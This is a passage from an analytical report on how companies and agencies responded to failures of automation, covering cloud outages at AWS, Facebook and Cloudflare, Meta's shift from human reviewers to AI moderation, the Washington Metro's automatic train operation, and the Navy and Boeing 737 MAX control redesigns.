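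Suppose part of the service has 1,000 servers and needs 800, and someone trying to remove 5 servers types 500 by mistake. The minimum stops the tool from removing more than 200, even if nobody notices the error. If the tool also removes only ten servers a minute, engineers have 20 minutes to notice before it reaches the minimum. The minimum is an interlock, while the slower pace gives people time to intervene, which is a form of human oversight.

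Amazon also began checking its other tools for similar safeguards and brought forward plans to divide S3 into smaller parts, called cells, that it could restart faster. It changed the console for its public status page too. The console had depended on S3, so Amazon could not update the status of individual services for the first two hours of the outage.

Facebook already had an audit tool to block dangerous commands when it suffered an outage on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the fibre-optic network linking its data centres, disconnected all the data centres. A bug stopped the audit tool from blocking the command. Facebook (2021) does not say whether a person or a script issued it.

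Another automated safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers help turn its web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. When one of these servers cannot reach the data centres, it is designed to treat this as a sign that its own connection is faulty and stop advertising its location to the rest of the internet. This is useful if one site is cut off and others can take over. But the whole backbone was down, so all the servers stopped advertising their locations, and nobody outside could find Facebook even though the servers were still working.

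The outage also cut off Facebook's engineers from the data centres and broke many of their tools. Facebook had to send people to the sites, where security measures meant to stop intruders slowed them down. They then brought services back gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. Facebook says its "storm" drills, in which it takes a data centre or a whole region offline, prepared them for this. It had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone, but it planned to look for ways to do so. Bainbridge's advice that operators practise for rare emergencies seems to apply here as well as in a chemical plant.

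Facebook published its account the day after the outage, while its internal review was still under way. The company promised stronger testing, drills and resilience but listed no specific change to the audit tool. It presumably fixed the bug in the tool, but when Communications of the ACM asked about it, a spokesman said the company had nothing further to share.

### Two outages that began inside the automation

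Amazon's database service, DynamoDB, failed in northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025 without anyone mistyping a command. Programs that use DynamoDB look up its name in DNS and receive the address of a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, and Amazon constantly changes the list of them. A program called the Planner writes new plans for where to send traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

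AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the Enactors came into conflict. They are labelled A and B here:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and Enactor B applied one of them.
3. Enactor A resumed. Its earlier check was now out of date, so it replaced the new plan with its old one.
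4. Enactor B ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, although that plan was now in use.
5. DynamoDB's main address in the region now led nowhere, and none of the Enactors could apply another plan.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the last step in a talk at an Amazon conference (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Amazon had added a feature to help with recovery, which let the Enactors return to the previous plan if a new one caused trouble. The code could not handle the case where the previous plan no longer existed, so the feature prevented recovery.

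Engineers restored the DNS records by hand in just over two and a half hours. One team alone received hundreds of alarms, and the only one that pointed to the cause got lost among them. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken.

By then the failure had spread to other Amazon services. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had to renew its connection to each physical machine, but there were so many that the attempts expired before they could finish. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

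New servers then started running before their network settings had arrived, which caused the automatic health checks on load balancers to repeatedly fail and pass. An automated safeguard then took healthy equipment out of service. Engineers switched off this safeguard at 9:36 am, which resolved the connection errors, and switched it back on at 2:09 pm. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

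Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 is harder to classify, because it began with a deliberate change by staff and spread automatically. Cloudflare handles traffic for other companies' websites and protects them from attack. One of its products scores each visit to help websites tell people from bots. The product uses a file of "features", or traits to look for, which Cloudflare's software rebuilds every five minutes and sends to its whole network.

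Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database's permissions caused this file to fill with duplicates. The file normally contained about 60 features, and the programs reading it could accept up to 200. The faulty version exceeded that limit, which crashed Cloudflare's newer traffic software. The older software kept running but gave every visit a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people.

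Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, so a new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate systems, coincidentally went down too. They eventually stopped the automatic distribution and inserted an old file by hand. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

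Companies often limit such damage through staged deployment, which means trying a change on a few machines before installing it everywhere. Cloudflare did this with the database but not with the file the database produced. If it had sent each new file to 1% of its machines, waited five minutes, and blocked the file when those machines crashed, the rest would have kept running on slightly older information. Cloudflare says it has to distribute the file quickly because attackers keep changing their tactics, but a five-minute delay seems worth accepting to avoid a global outage.

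None of the four remedies Cloudflare listed was to slow down distribution:

- check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users
- add more global kill switches for individual features
- stop error reports from using up a machine's resources
- review how its traffic software responds to errors

Cloudflare does not say what would trigger the kill switches. If a person has to trigger them, they add human control, but only the power to stop a feature. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet performance, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. This alone does not show that the remedies failed, since Cloudflare had less than three weeks to carry them out.

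### Eight days without automation

After the DynamoDB failure, AWS announced that it had disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. This was meant as a temporary shutdown, not a return to human control; the next sentence of the announcement begins "In advance of re-enabling this automation". According to Kazuya's transcript, the automation was back within about eight days.

| Date in October 2025 | What Amazon did |
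|---|---|
| 20 October | Finished switching off the automation in every region |
| 22 October | Had a repair that it had tested |
| 24 October | Installed the repair in one region |
| 28 October | Had the repair in every region, with the automation running again |

People probably did not do the Planner's work during those eight days either. Howard describes the shutdown as a way to "freeze the world in place", and says that Amazon could not necessarily add capacity while it lasted. Services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many for people to keep updating by hand. In the five classes of remedy, the shutdown is therefore closer to a temporary withdrawal than to restored manual operation. Amazon could do this because DynamoDB had no urgent need for more capacity. The same approach would not work for Knight Capital's router or a car on the road, because a frozen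 trading position can keep losing money and a moving car cannot keep its steering fixed.

Amazon also relied on software to determine when the automation was safe to restart. Ordinary tests might run a million times without reproducing the unlucky timing, so engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system could be in, and used a program to search it for dangerous sequences. They found that the original design was sound but the code had gradually departed from it.

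Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q, helped the engineers build the model and compare it with the code. It also searched the logs for the sequence of events that led to the outage, and picked out a failure at 6:49:33 UTC. The outage had begun at 6:48, so this failure was an effect, not the cause. The finding still helped engineers narrow their search, but a person had to notice that the failure came after the outage began.

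In the longer term, Amazon also plans to divide DynamoDB's DNS automation into cells, each with its own DNS name and its own system for managing it. One faulty update could then no longer affect the whole region. The amount of automation would stay the same or grow.

### Whether the starting point changes the remedy

The changes listed in the published postmortems do not follow the immediate causes of the outages. Following them would have meant tighter rules for staff after a typing error and more human control after a software conflict.

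| Outage | What started it | Automated safeguards listed | Other changes listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 2017 | A mistyped command | Slower removal of servers; a minimum capacity | Checks of other tools; faster restarts |
| Facebook, 2021 | A maintenance command that a faulty tool let through | None specified | More testing and drills |
| Amazon DynamoDB, 2025 | Two automatic processes in conflict | Protection against wrong DNS plans; a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove; better control of overload | Repair of the timing fault; new tests of recovery |
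| Cloudflare, 2025 | A database change that spoiled an automatically produced file | Stricter checks on configuration files | Kill switches; limits on error reports; a review of error handling |

Amazon's lists of fixes after its 2017 and 2025 outages contain almost the same remedy. In 2017 it limited how quickly an employee's command could remove servers, and in 2025 it limited how much capacity a load balancer's automatic failover could remove. This makes sense because losing too much capacity at once does the same harm whether a person or a program removes it. Whether a person or automation started the outage did affect the interim response. In 2025 Amazon switched off the faulty automation until it could be repaired, but the 2017 summary doesn't mention barring staff from using the faulty tool.

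None of the companies said it would require a second person to approve dangerous commands, as the New York Stock Exchange did for failed checks. A colleague might have spotted the S3 typing error. But Amazon calls removing capacity a "key operational practice", and a colleague who had to approve such commands all day could soon start approving them without checking.

Cloud companies contrast more sharply with hospitals, where investigators mostly recommended training. A cloud company's engineers can often rewrite the tool that failed. Blameless postmortems also encourage them to look for faults in the tool, so this convention may partly explain why so many of the remedies were software changes.

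A convention that protects the operator from blame can also protect whoever decided to automate the task. None of the four accounts blames that decision. AWS's account explains how the automation erased an address, but also calls automation "crucial" to keeping DynamoDB's DNS records up to date.

### How often people have to step in

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a larger collection of public reports on software failures, gives some idea of how often people take part in recovery. InfoQ, a software news site, describes the database as an attempt to copy what the airline industry has done with accident reports.

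For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), Courtney Nash, who runs the database, searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" and "self-healing". She narrowed the 459 results to 189 and coded them by whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, made it harder to fix or helped to solve it. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation, or about 142 if the figure covers all 189.

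That percentage describes how incidents were handled, not what companies changed afterwards. The DynamoDB outage would count towards it because engineers had to restore the records by hand, even though the automation was running again eight days later. Nash also had a code for "action item", which could show how often companies respond to such incidents with more automation, but her slides give no figure for it. The study therefore does not test Allspaw's impression that many do.

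The 75% probably also overstates how often automation needs human help. If a program detects a fault and repairs it within seconds, customers may notice nothing and the company has little reason to publish a report. AWS promises a public summary only when a problem has a broad and significant effect on customers, for example by disabling a significant share of a service's infrastructure.

Companies also write these reports partly to keep their customers. Amazon's accounts include apologies and reminders of its record of reliability, and Cloudflare published its list of remedies on the day of the outage, before it could have carried most of them out. Howard acknowledged that some wording in Amazon's public summary was too ambiguous, including the phrase "unusual delays", which customers had asked about. Amazon also writes an internal postmortem, the Correction of Error, which teams across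 AWS review. If Amazon had decided, without announcing it, that a person must approve certain changes, the decision would probably appear there.

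## Content moderation at Facebook and Meta since 2016

The cloud companies listed their remedies soon after each outage, so their postmortems can't show how long the changes lasted. Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, has a longer record. Over ten years it has shifted the work of removing harmful posts between people and software in both directions. Only one of the main shifts, in January 2025, followed an admission that automation was making too many mistakes. By May 2025, Meta was already using newer AI to remove posts from its reviewers' queues.

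| Date | What changed | Did an automation failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Facebook removed the editors of its Trending news list | No; critics had accused the editors of political bias |
| 2017–2018 | Facebook hired thousands of reviewers | Partly; neither software nor people had caught violent videos in time |
| March 2020 | Software took over work from reviewers whom Facebook had sent home | No; the cause was the pandemic |
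| January 2025 | Meta narrowed automatic enforcement | Yes, although politics probably mattered too |
| 2025–2026 | AI replaced contract reviewers and some internal risk reviewers | No; the causes were new technology, speed and probably cost |

### How a threshold divides the work

Meta finds possible violations through user reports and classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, software removes most violating posts automatically and sends some others to review teams. It also removes near-copies of posts that Meta has already taken down. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* explains that the reviewers' decisions then help train the classifiers.

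Reporting a post does not guarantee that a person will look at it. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), Meta decides which posts get human review partly by how serious the threat seems and how widely a post is likely to spread.

The share of work that people get depends largely on the confidence threshold, the score above which software removes a post without asking anyone. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts:

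| Classifier's score | Posts | Posts that really break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 200 | 196 |
| 80% to 94% | 300 | 264 |
| 50% to 79% | 500 | 325 |

With the threshold at 95%, the software removes 200 posts, four of them wrongly, and people review the other 800. If the company lowers the threshold to 80%, the software removes 500 posts, 40 of them wrongly, and people review the other 500.

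Raising the threshold back to 95% reverses this only if there are still reviewers to check the 300 posts in the middle row. Otherwise those posts stay up, including the 264 that break the rules. A company can therefore have its software remove fewer posts without restoring human control.

### The Trending editors

Facebook launched Trending in 2014 to show users the most discussed topics of the day. An algorithm suggested topics, and human editors chose among them and wrote short descriptions. In May 2016 a news report alleged that the editors had suppressed conservative news, and Republican members of Congress demanded an explanation. Facebook said its own investigation found no evidence of bias (Abutaleb, 2016, *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors*, Reuters).

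Facebook nevertheless made Trending more automated that August and stopped having people write the descriptions. In *Search FYI*, Facebook said that writing summaries by hand made it hard to offer Trending to more people, and that automation was "something we always hoped to do". Even if so, the timing suggests that the accusations at least brought the change forward. This resembles the step in Bainbridge's spiral where an owner automates because people have taken the blame, except that Facebook denied that the people had done anything wrong.

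Three days later, Trending featured a false story about the television presenter Megyn Kelly, which seems to have stayed there for several hours, according to NDTV's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*. The algorithm selected topics that had many mentions and a sudden rise in mentions, and a false story can have both. Facebook did not bring back the old editorial team. In January 2017 it changed the algorithm to use the number of publishers covering a topic, and in June 2018 it dropped Trending. Of the five classes of remedy, Facebook tried an automated safeguard first and then withdrawal.

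### Hiring people while training machines

Facebook then made its largest move towards human review. In May 2017, after people had broadcast killings and suicides on the site, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it had. The total reached about 15,000 by the end of 2018. Meta's undated page *Detecting violations* also gives a total of over 15,000.

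These hires increased human control, but they did not give people back a task that software had taken over. Facebook needed more people partly because its software was not good enough to do the job in some areas. In 2017, according to Meta, software found only 24% of the hate speech that Facebook removed, so users or staff had to find the rest.

Facebook also expanded automation while it was hiring reviewers. Software found 80.5% of the hate speech that Facebook removed in 2019 and 94.7% a year later. These percentages count posts that software found first, though a person may still have made the final decision. Given these figures, it is still hard to describe 2017 and 2018 as a shift away from automation. The new reviewers made thousands of decisions that could be used to train classifiers, so hiring them probably made later automation easier.

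### The pandemic

In March 2020, Facebook initially asked reviewers to keep coming to work because it lacked the secure technology they needed to moderate from home. After public criticism, it arranged for its contractors to send all reviewers home with pay (World Economic Forum, 2020). Software took on more of the work. Facebook said it expected more mistakes and probably would not review disputed posts a second time, according to WITNESS's *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020).

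The results varied widely by type of post. Facebook removed or otherwise acted on 9.6 million posts for hate speech in the first quarter of 2020 and 22.5 million in the second. For suicide and self-injury, the number fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, which Facebook attributed to having fewer reviewers. Appeals also dropped sharply, but only because Facebook could not always offer them, so the drop does not show that users were happier. Without those appeals, Facebook lost one of its better ways of discovering errors.

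Some of this emergency arrangement became normal practice. In August, Facebook (2020) announced that it would use automated systems first for all types of violation, as it already did for spam. These systems would remove more posts where a violation was extremely likely, while people concentrated on cases that needed judgement, such as bullying. No automation failure prompted the change in March, and the errors Facebook expected did not lead it to restore the old division of work.

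The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and finances, provides an outside check on its decisions. In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's pictures about breast cancer symptoms because they showed nipples, although the rules allowed this for health campaigns. In January 2021 the Board criticised the lack of proper human oversight and asked Meta to let users appeal to a person in some cases. Meta improved the software's ability to recognise text about breast cancer. In one month of 2023, this change meant that about 2,500 posts the software would otherwise have removed went to human reviewers. Meta therefore restored some human control after the failure, but only for a tiny share of posts.

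Lawsuits also made human review more costly. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. Former contract moderators in Kenya have also sued, after earning $1.50 an hour to watch extremely violent material, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*. But Meta has not cited these lawsuits as a reason for automating. It came closest in its March 2026 announcement on AI enforcement, which described repetitive reviews of graphic content as better suited to technology.

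### "Too many mistakes"

Meta admitted in December 2024 that its error rates were too high (The National News Desk, *Meta says it’s moderating too harshly with more scrutiny coming*, 2024). On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced a retreat from what he called "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2025). His colleague Joel Kaplan blamed the use of automated systems to scan for every kind of violation.

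In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day. It estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

Politics probably also influenced the response. Donald Trump was about to take office, and an NPR report carried by WYSU (2025) described Zuckerberg's efforts to win his favour. Meta also ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its hate speech rules, neither of which was necessary to make classifiers more accurate.

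Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the remedies. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post. For less severe violations, it relied more on users to spot and report posts, though they could not remove them. It had also added staff to handle appeals. Some of these measures gave people a larger role, but most made the software act less often.

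By the end of March 2025, Meta said, it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. By August the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today objects that a company which removes fewer posts will naturally make fewer mistakes. Removals had fallen a great deal, as these figures from EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* show:

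| Removals on Facebook and Instagram | January–March 2024 | January–March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | 3.4 million | −54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | −35% |

Halving removals would halve wrongful removals even if the software were no more accurate, but more violations would stay up. Meta estimated that violent and graphic posts rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, partly because of its work to reduce mistakes. That is still a small share of views, but it is an increase of roughly 40%.

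Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of accuracy. Meta first published it for the third quarter of 2025, when it was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025)). By the middle of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If these figures are comparable with the estimate for December 2024, accuracy improved, but by less than the fall in mistakes in the United States suggests.

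### Replacing the reviewers

Meta automated other work while this retreat was still under way. In May 2025 it reported that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, were clearing some harmless posts from its reviewers' queues. That spring it also ended a contract with Telus, a moderation company in Barcelona. This affected 2,059 workers, according to a Spanish union cited in Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*. Meta denied that ending the contract reduced its capacity to moderate.

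Meta was also automating a different human check, the staff review of a new product or feature's risks before launch. WYSU linked this partly to a push to move faster against competitors such as TikTok and OpenAI. In October, Meta told its risk staff that it needed fewer of them because automated reviews had replaced manual ones. Thubron's *Meta openly links fresh layoffs to AI-driven automation* reported that the executive in charge said the change had made compliance more accurate and reliable.

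In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said that in early tests the AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said that people would still play a key role in decisions such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

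By June, LLMs had replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and pointed to tests in which LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Meta may have had both motives, since a system that works better and saves billions of dollars would meet both aims.

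Failures did not visibly slow Meta's plan to replace content reviewers with AI. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongly flagged posts (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, notes that Meta also kept to its plan after a breach at Instagram. A security breach is not necessarily a moderation failure, however.

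In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. They said the AI often removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) adds that nobody has independently verified the 13% figure. Even if the figure is right, it is an average, so the AI could be worse than people in some languages. Total errors would also not fall if the AI made 15% more decisions than people had.

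Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The count includes only incidents the group documented, and better publicity could account for some of the rise. Meta's precision figures did not fall over this period, but they cover posts, while many of the complaints concern suspended accounts. In June 2026 the Oversight Board recommended more effective appeals for disabled accounts, with human review in difficult cases.

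### Oscillation or trend

Meta's record so far fits a trend towards automation with interruptions better than the swings between caution and speed that some research on organisations would predict. The hiring of reviewers in 2017 and 2018 coincided with rapid growth in automatic detection, and the retreat of 2025 mostly reduced enforcement. If the trend continues, each return to human reviewers should be smaller or shorter than the last, whereas a company that swings should hire reviewers again after the next scandal. But the record is too limited to support a confident forecast, because it covers one company and five changes of direction, only one of which clearly followed an automation failure.

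Meta's headline percentages cannot show whether it restored human control or added automation, because they measure different things. The 94.7% for 2020 is the share of removed hate speech that software found first. Báo Gia Lai reports Meta as saying that AI did about 90% of all moderation work in 2025. The half reported in June 2026 is a share of the requests that would otherwise have gone to people. The drop from 94.7% to half therefore does not show that Meta became less automated.

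Four figures, measured the same way each year, would be more useful:

- the number of reviewers, including contractors, for each language
- the share of removals that no person approved
- the share of appeals that a person decided
- the share of automatic and of human decisions that Meta later reversed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish figures including the number of reviewers for each official EU language and the error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms calculate these figures themselves, though independent auditors must check their compliance with the Act every year. The Act also forbids platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means, which should keep some people involved in Meta's moderation in Europe.

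Measuring a moderation system's error rate requires a method that does not make the same mistakes as the system. Meta said in March 2026 that it would begin using AI to help measure how many violating posts remain on its platforms. If similar models remove posts and measure what remains, both may miss the same violations. Meta's figures would then be too low, especially for the kinds of violation its software is worst at detecting.

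## Cases in which manual control came back

Most owners in the cases so far responded to failure with automatic limits, repairs or training. A deliberate search for cases in which manual control came back found one unusually clear example, the Washington Metro, which stopped driving its trains automatically after a fatal crash in June 2009 and did not fully resume for almost 16 years. Other well-known reversals, on a warship, an airliner and two government benefit systems, restored less human control than readers would expect from the headlines.

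### Two crashes, nine months apart

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the engineer's failure to respond to the signal because he was texting, and that the lack of positive train control contributed. Positive train control links sensors on the train and the track to computers that apply the brakes if the engineer misses a cue.

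In October 2008, more than a year before the NTSB finished its investigation, Congress passed a law requiring railways to install positive train control on many lines. The NTSB had been calling for such a system since 1970, according to *Off track on safer trains* (2013), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece giving the investigators' view. By January 2021, it had investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, which killed 305 people, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. Chatsworth resembles the step in Bainbridge's spiral where a person's failure leads to more automation, but engineers still drive the trains, and the system brakes only when they fail to.

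In the second crash, on 22 June 2009 near Fort Totten station in Washington, a Metro train under computer control hit the back of a stopped train. This time the operator of the moving train, who was among the nine people killed, had done nothing wrong.

### How a track circuit lost a train

Metro located its trains with track circuits. In each circuit, a transmitter sends a signal along a stretch of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so a receiver that picks up nothing reports that a train is there. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how this failed:

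1. On 17 June, workers replaced a part of one circuit and the transmitter's power went up. The ageing electronics began to produce a stray signal, which reached the receiver through a metal equipment rack and a shared power supply instead of the rails.
2. The stray signal looked like a valid one, so for five days the circuit reported empty track under almost every train that crossed it. An undetected train received no speed command, which the system treated as an order to stop, but a train at normal speed could roll on to the next circuit and reappear.
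3. On 22 June, train 214 was following another train closely. It entered the circuit at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45, and came to rest entirely inside it.
4. With no train showing ahead, the system gave train 112 a speed of 55 mph. About 48 seconds later it hit train 214. The operator had pressed the emergency brake, but a curve had hidden the stopped train until it was too late.

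One part of Metro's automatic control system kept trains apart by setting a maximum speed for each, and another part drove them. The fault was in the first part, which also applied to trains driven manually. Train 214 was under manual control, against Metro's rules, because its operator didn't trust the computer to stop properly at stations. The NTSB concluded that the circuit would have failed to detect the train in either mode.

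Switching off automatic driving therefore did not remove the fault. It may have made such a fault slightly less dangerous, since an operator who works the throttle may watch the track more closely and take blind curves more slowly. The NTSB thought the operator of train 112 had probably come to trust a system that had stopped her train correctly many times before. Manual driving was a reasonable precaution while nobody knew the cause, but it was a weak remedy once the cause was known.

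In July 2009, the NTSB instead urged Metro to check its track data continuously and generate automatic alerts that would stop or slow trains when one disappeared from the data. It later blamed the crash on the faulty circuit and on Metro's failure to adopt a better circuit test, a finding that did not call for manual driving. Metro had developed the test after two near-collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew it.

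The NTSB had been more critical of automatic driving after an earlier Metro accident, in January 1996, when a train under computer control slid on icy track at Shady Grove station and killed its operator. Metro's operations chief had told operators to drive manually only in emergencies, because he thought manual braking was wearing out the wheels. According to an article on the website of the rail union BLET, the NTSB concluded that Metro relied too heavily on its computers. Yet automatic driving was still Metro's normal mode in 2009.

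### Almost sixteen years of driving by hand

Metro ordered its operators to drive manually within a day of the Fort Totten crash, and its general manager called this a precaution until the investigation provided more information. Greater Greater Washington's *While still working on train automation, Metro makes moves* explains why manual driving continued after the investigation ended. Metro restored automatic driving on the Red Line for a few months in 2015, then switched it off again. After a passenger's death and two derailments, it prioritised track repairs, and in 2017 it said it had "more pressing concerns". By 2021, many operators who had used automatic driving in regular service no longer drove trains.

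Metro's staff had lost practice in running the automated system, the reverse of Bainbridge's worry that people would forget how to do a job that a machine had taken over. Metro also had to check equipment on the trains and tracks, rewrite rules that protected track workers, and satisfy a new regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC). In 2021, the commission found that the departments involved seemed not to know what the others were doing.

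Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024, to the Green and Yellow lines in May 2025 and to the other three lines on 15 June 2025. Metro says it has cut eight minutes from end-to-end Red Line journeys and is cheaper (WMATA, *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation*, 2025). The eight-minute figure probably overstates the time lost to manual driving, because Metro raised its top speed at the same time, from 59 mph for human drivers to 75 mph for the computer.

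The safety benefits were smaller than officials had suggested. They expected automatic driving to eliminate most cases in which trains overran a platform or passed a red signal, according to the railway magazine *Trains*. The regulator, WMSC, checked the claim about red signals in *Red Signal Overruns* (2025). Trains and maintenance vehicles had passed red signals 42 times since January 2021, and automatic driving could have prevented six of those cases. The rest happened in rail yards, involved maintenance vehicles, or occurred in situations where Metro would still have used manual driving.

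Platform overruns became more common at first:

| Period | How the trains ran | Platform overruns |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | Manual, all lines | 144 |
| January to September 2024 | Manual, all lines | 155 |
| Mid-December 2024 to late January 2025 | Mostly automatic, Red Line only | 133 |
| Mid-December 2024 to early April 2025 | Mostly automatic, Red Line only | About 220 |

The first two figures come from WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024), the third from WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) and the last from WTOP's *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (2025). If the figures count the same thing, one line had nearly as many overruns in six weeks as the whole system had in a year of manual driving. Metro answers that 99.98% of about 1.16 million automatic stops were correct (WMATA's *ATO Update* (2025)). That rate is very good, but it leaves around 230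 bad stops, and human drivers appear to have done better.

Part of the problem was how operators and the computer shared the work. Metro traced the overruns to two buttons, one that stopped automatic driving and one that cancelled a station stop. It retrained operators in using the first and began disabling the second, taking away a control they had been using. The regulator required a plan for disabling that button before Metro could extend automatic driving to more lines. Metro later reported that overruns had fallen by 70%.

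Operators still drive in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line. But Metro now plans more automation than it had before the crash. In April 2026, its board approved a $913 million upgrade of the Red Line, with platform barriers and new signals. Trains could run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*. Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, told the AP that the crash had "paralyzed" further automation for years. Union leaders object, warning that passengers would have to evacuate by themselves beside an electrified rail.

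Saving on wages is only a small part of Metro's case for full automation. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025) estimates that it would cut the Red Line's costs by up to $13 million a year and bring the region up to $93 million a year in benefits such as shorter journeys and fewer deaths. The plan also estimates that extra trains would be up to 41% cheaper to run. WMATA made these estimates while seeking money for the project.

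### Throttles on a destroyer

In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The crew had been moving control of speed and steering between touchscreen stations. A sailor who meant to slow both propellers slowed only one, which helped turn the ship. The NTSB's report, quoted in Task & Purpose, concluded that the design of the touchscreens had made operator errors more likely, but that the root cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures.

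When the US Navy surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touchscreens. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that the Navy would begin returning its destroyers to physical throttles within 18 to 24 months. Sailors can feel a physical throttle's position and easily tell whether both propellers have the same setting.

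Sailors were steering the McCain throughout. The Navy changed the controls they used but did not take a task back from a machine, although the change is often described as a turn against automation. A Navy spokeswoman told Task & Purpose that the throttles would complement the touchscreens. Of the five classes of remedy, the change is closest to a repair, though it does make human control more effective.

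### The 737 MAX and the pilot's hands

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high. Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed its handling. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

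After the first crash, Boeing's immediate response was to remind pilots of an existing checklist, which told them to switch off the electric motor that moved the tail's stabiliser and turn a wheel by hand instead. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second crash switched off the motor. But the plane was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail for them to turn the wheel, and they switched the motor back on.

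Regulators around the world then grounded the plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed it to fly again after 20 months, and set out the changes in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020):

- MCAS now compares the plane's two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the nose rises too far.
- It can never push harder than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.
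- Pilots must train for an MCAS failure in a simulator, which Boeing had previously persuaded the FAA not to require.

The first two changes are automated safeguards and the last is procedural. The third uses an automatic limit to guarantee that a person can overpower the machine. In Baum and Laux's terms, the pilots already had a switch, and Boeing made it strong enough to work. But Boeing kept MCAS. Without it, the plane's handling would not have met the certification rules, so there was no simple manual version to go back to.

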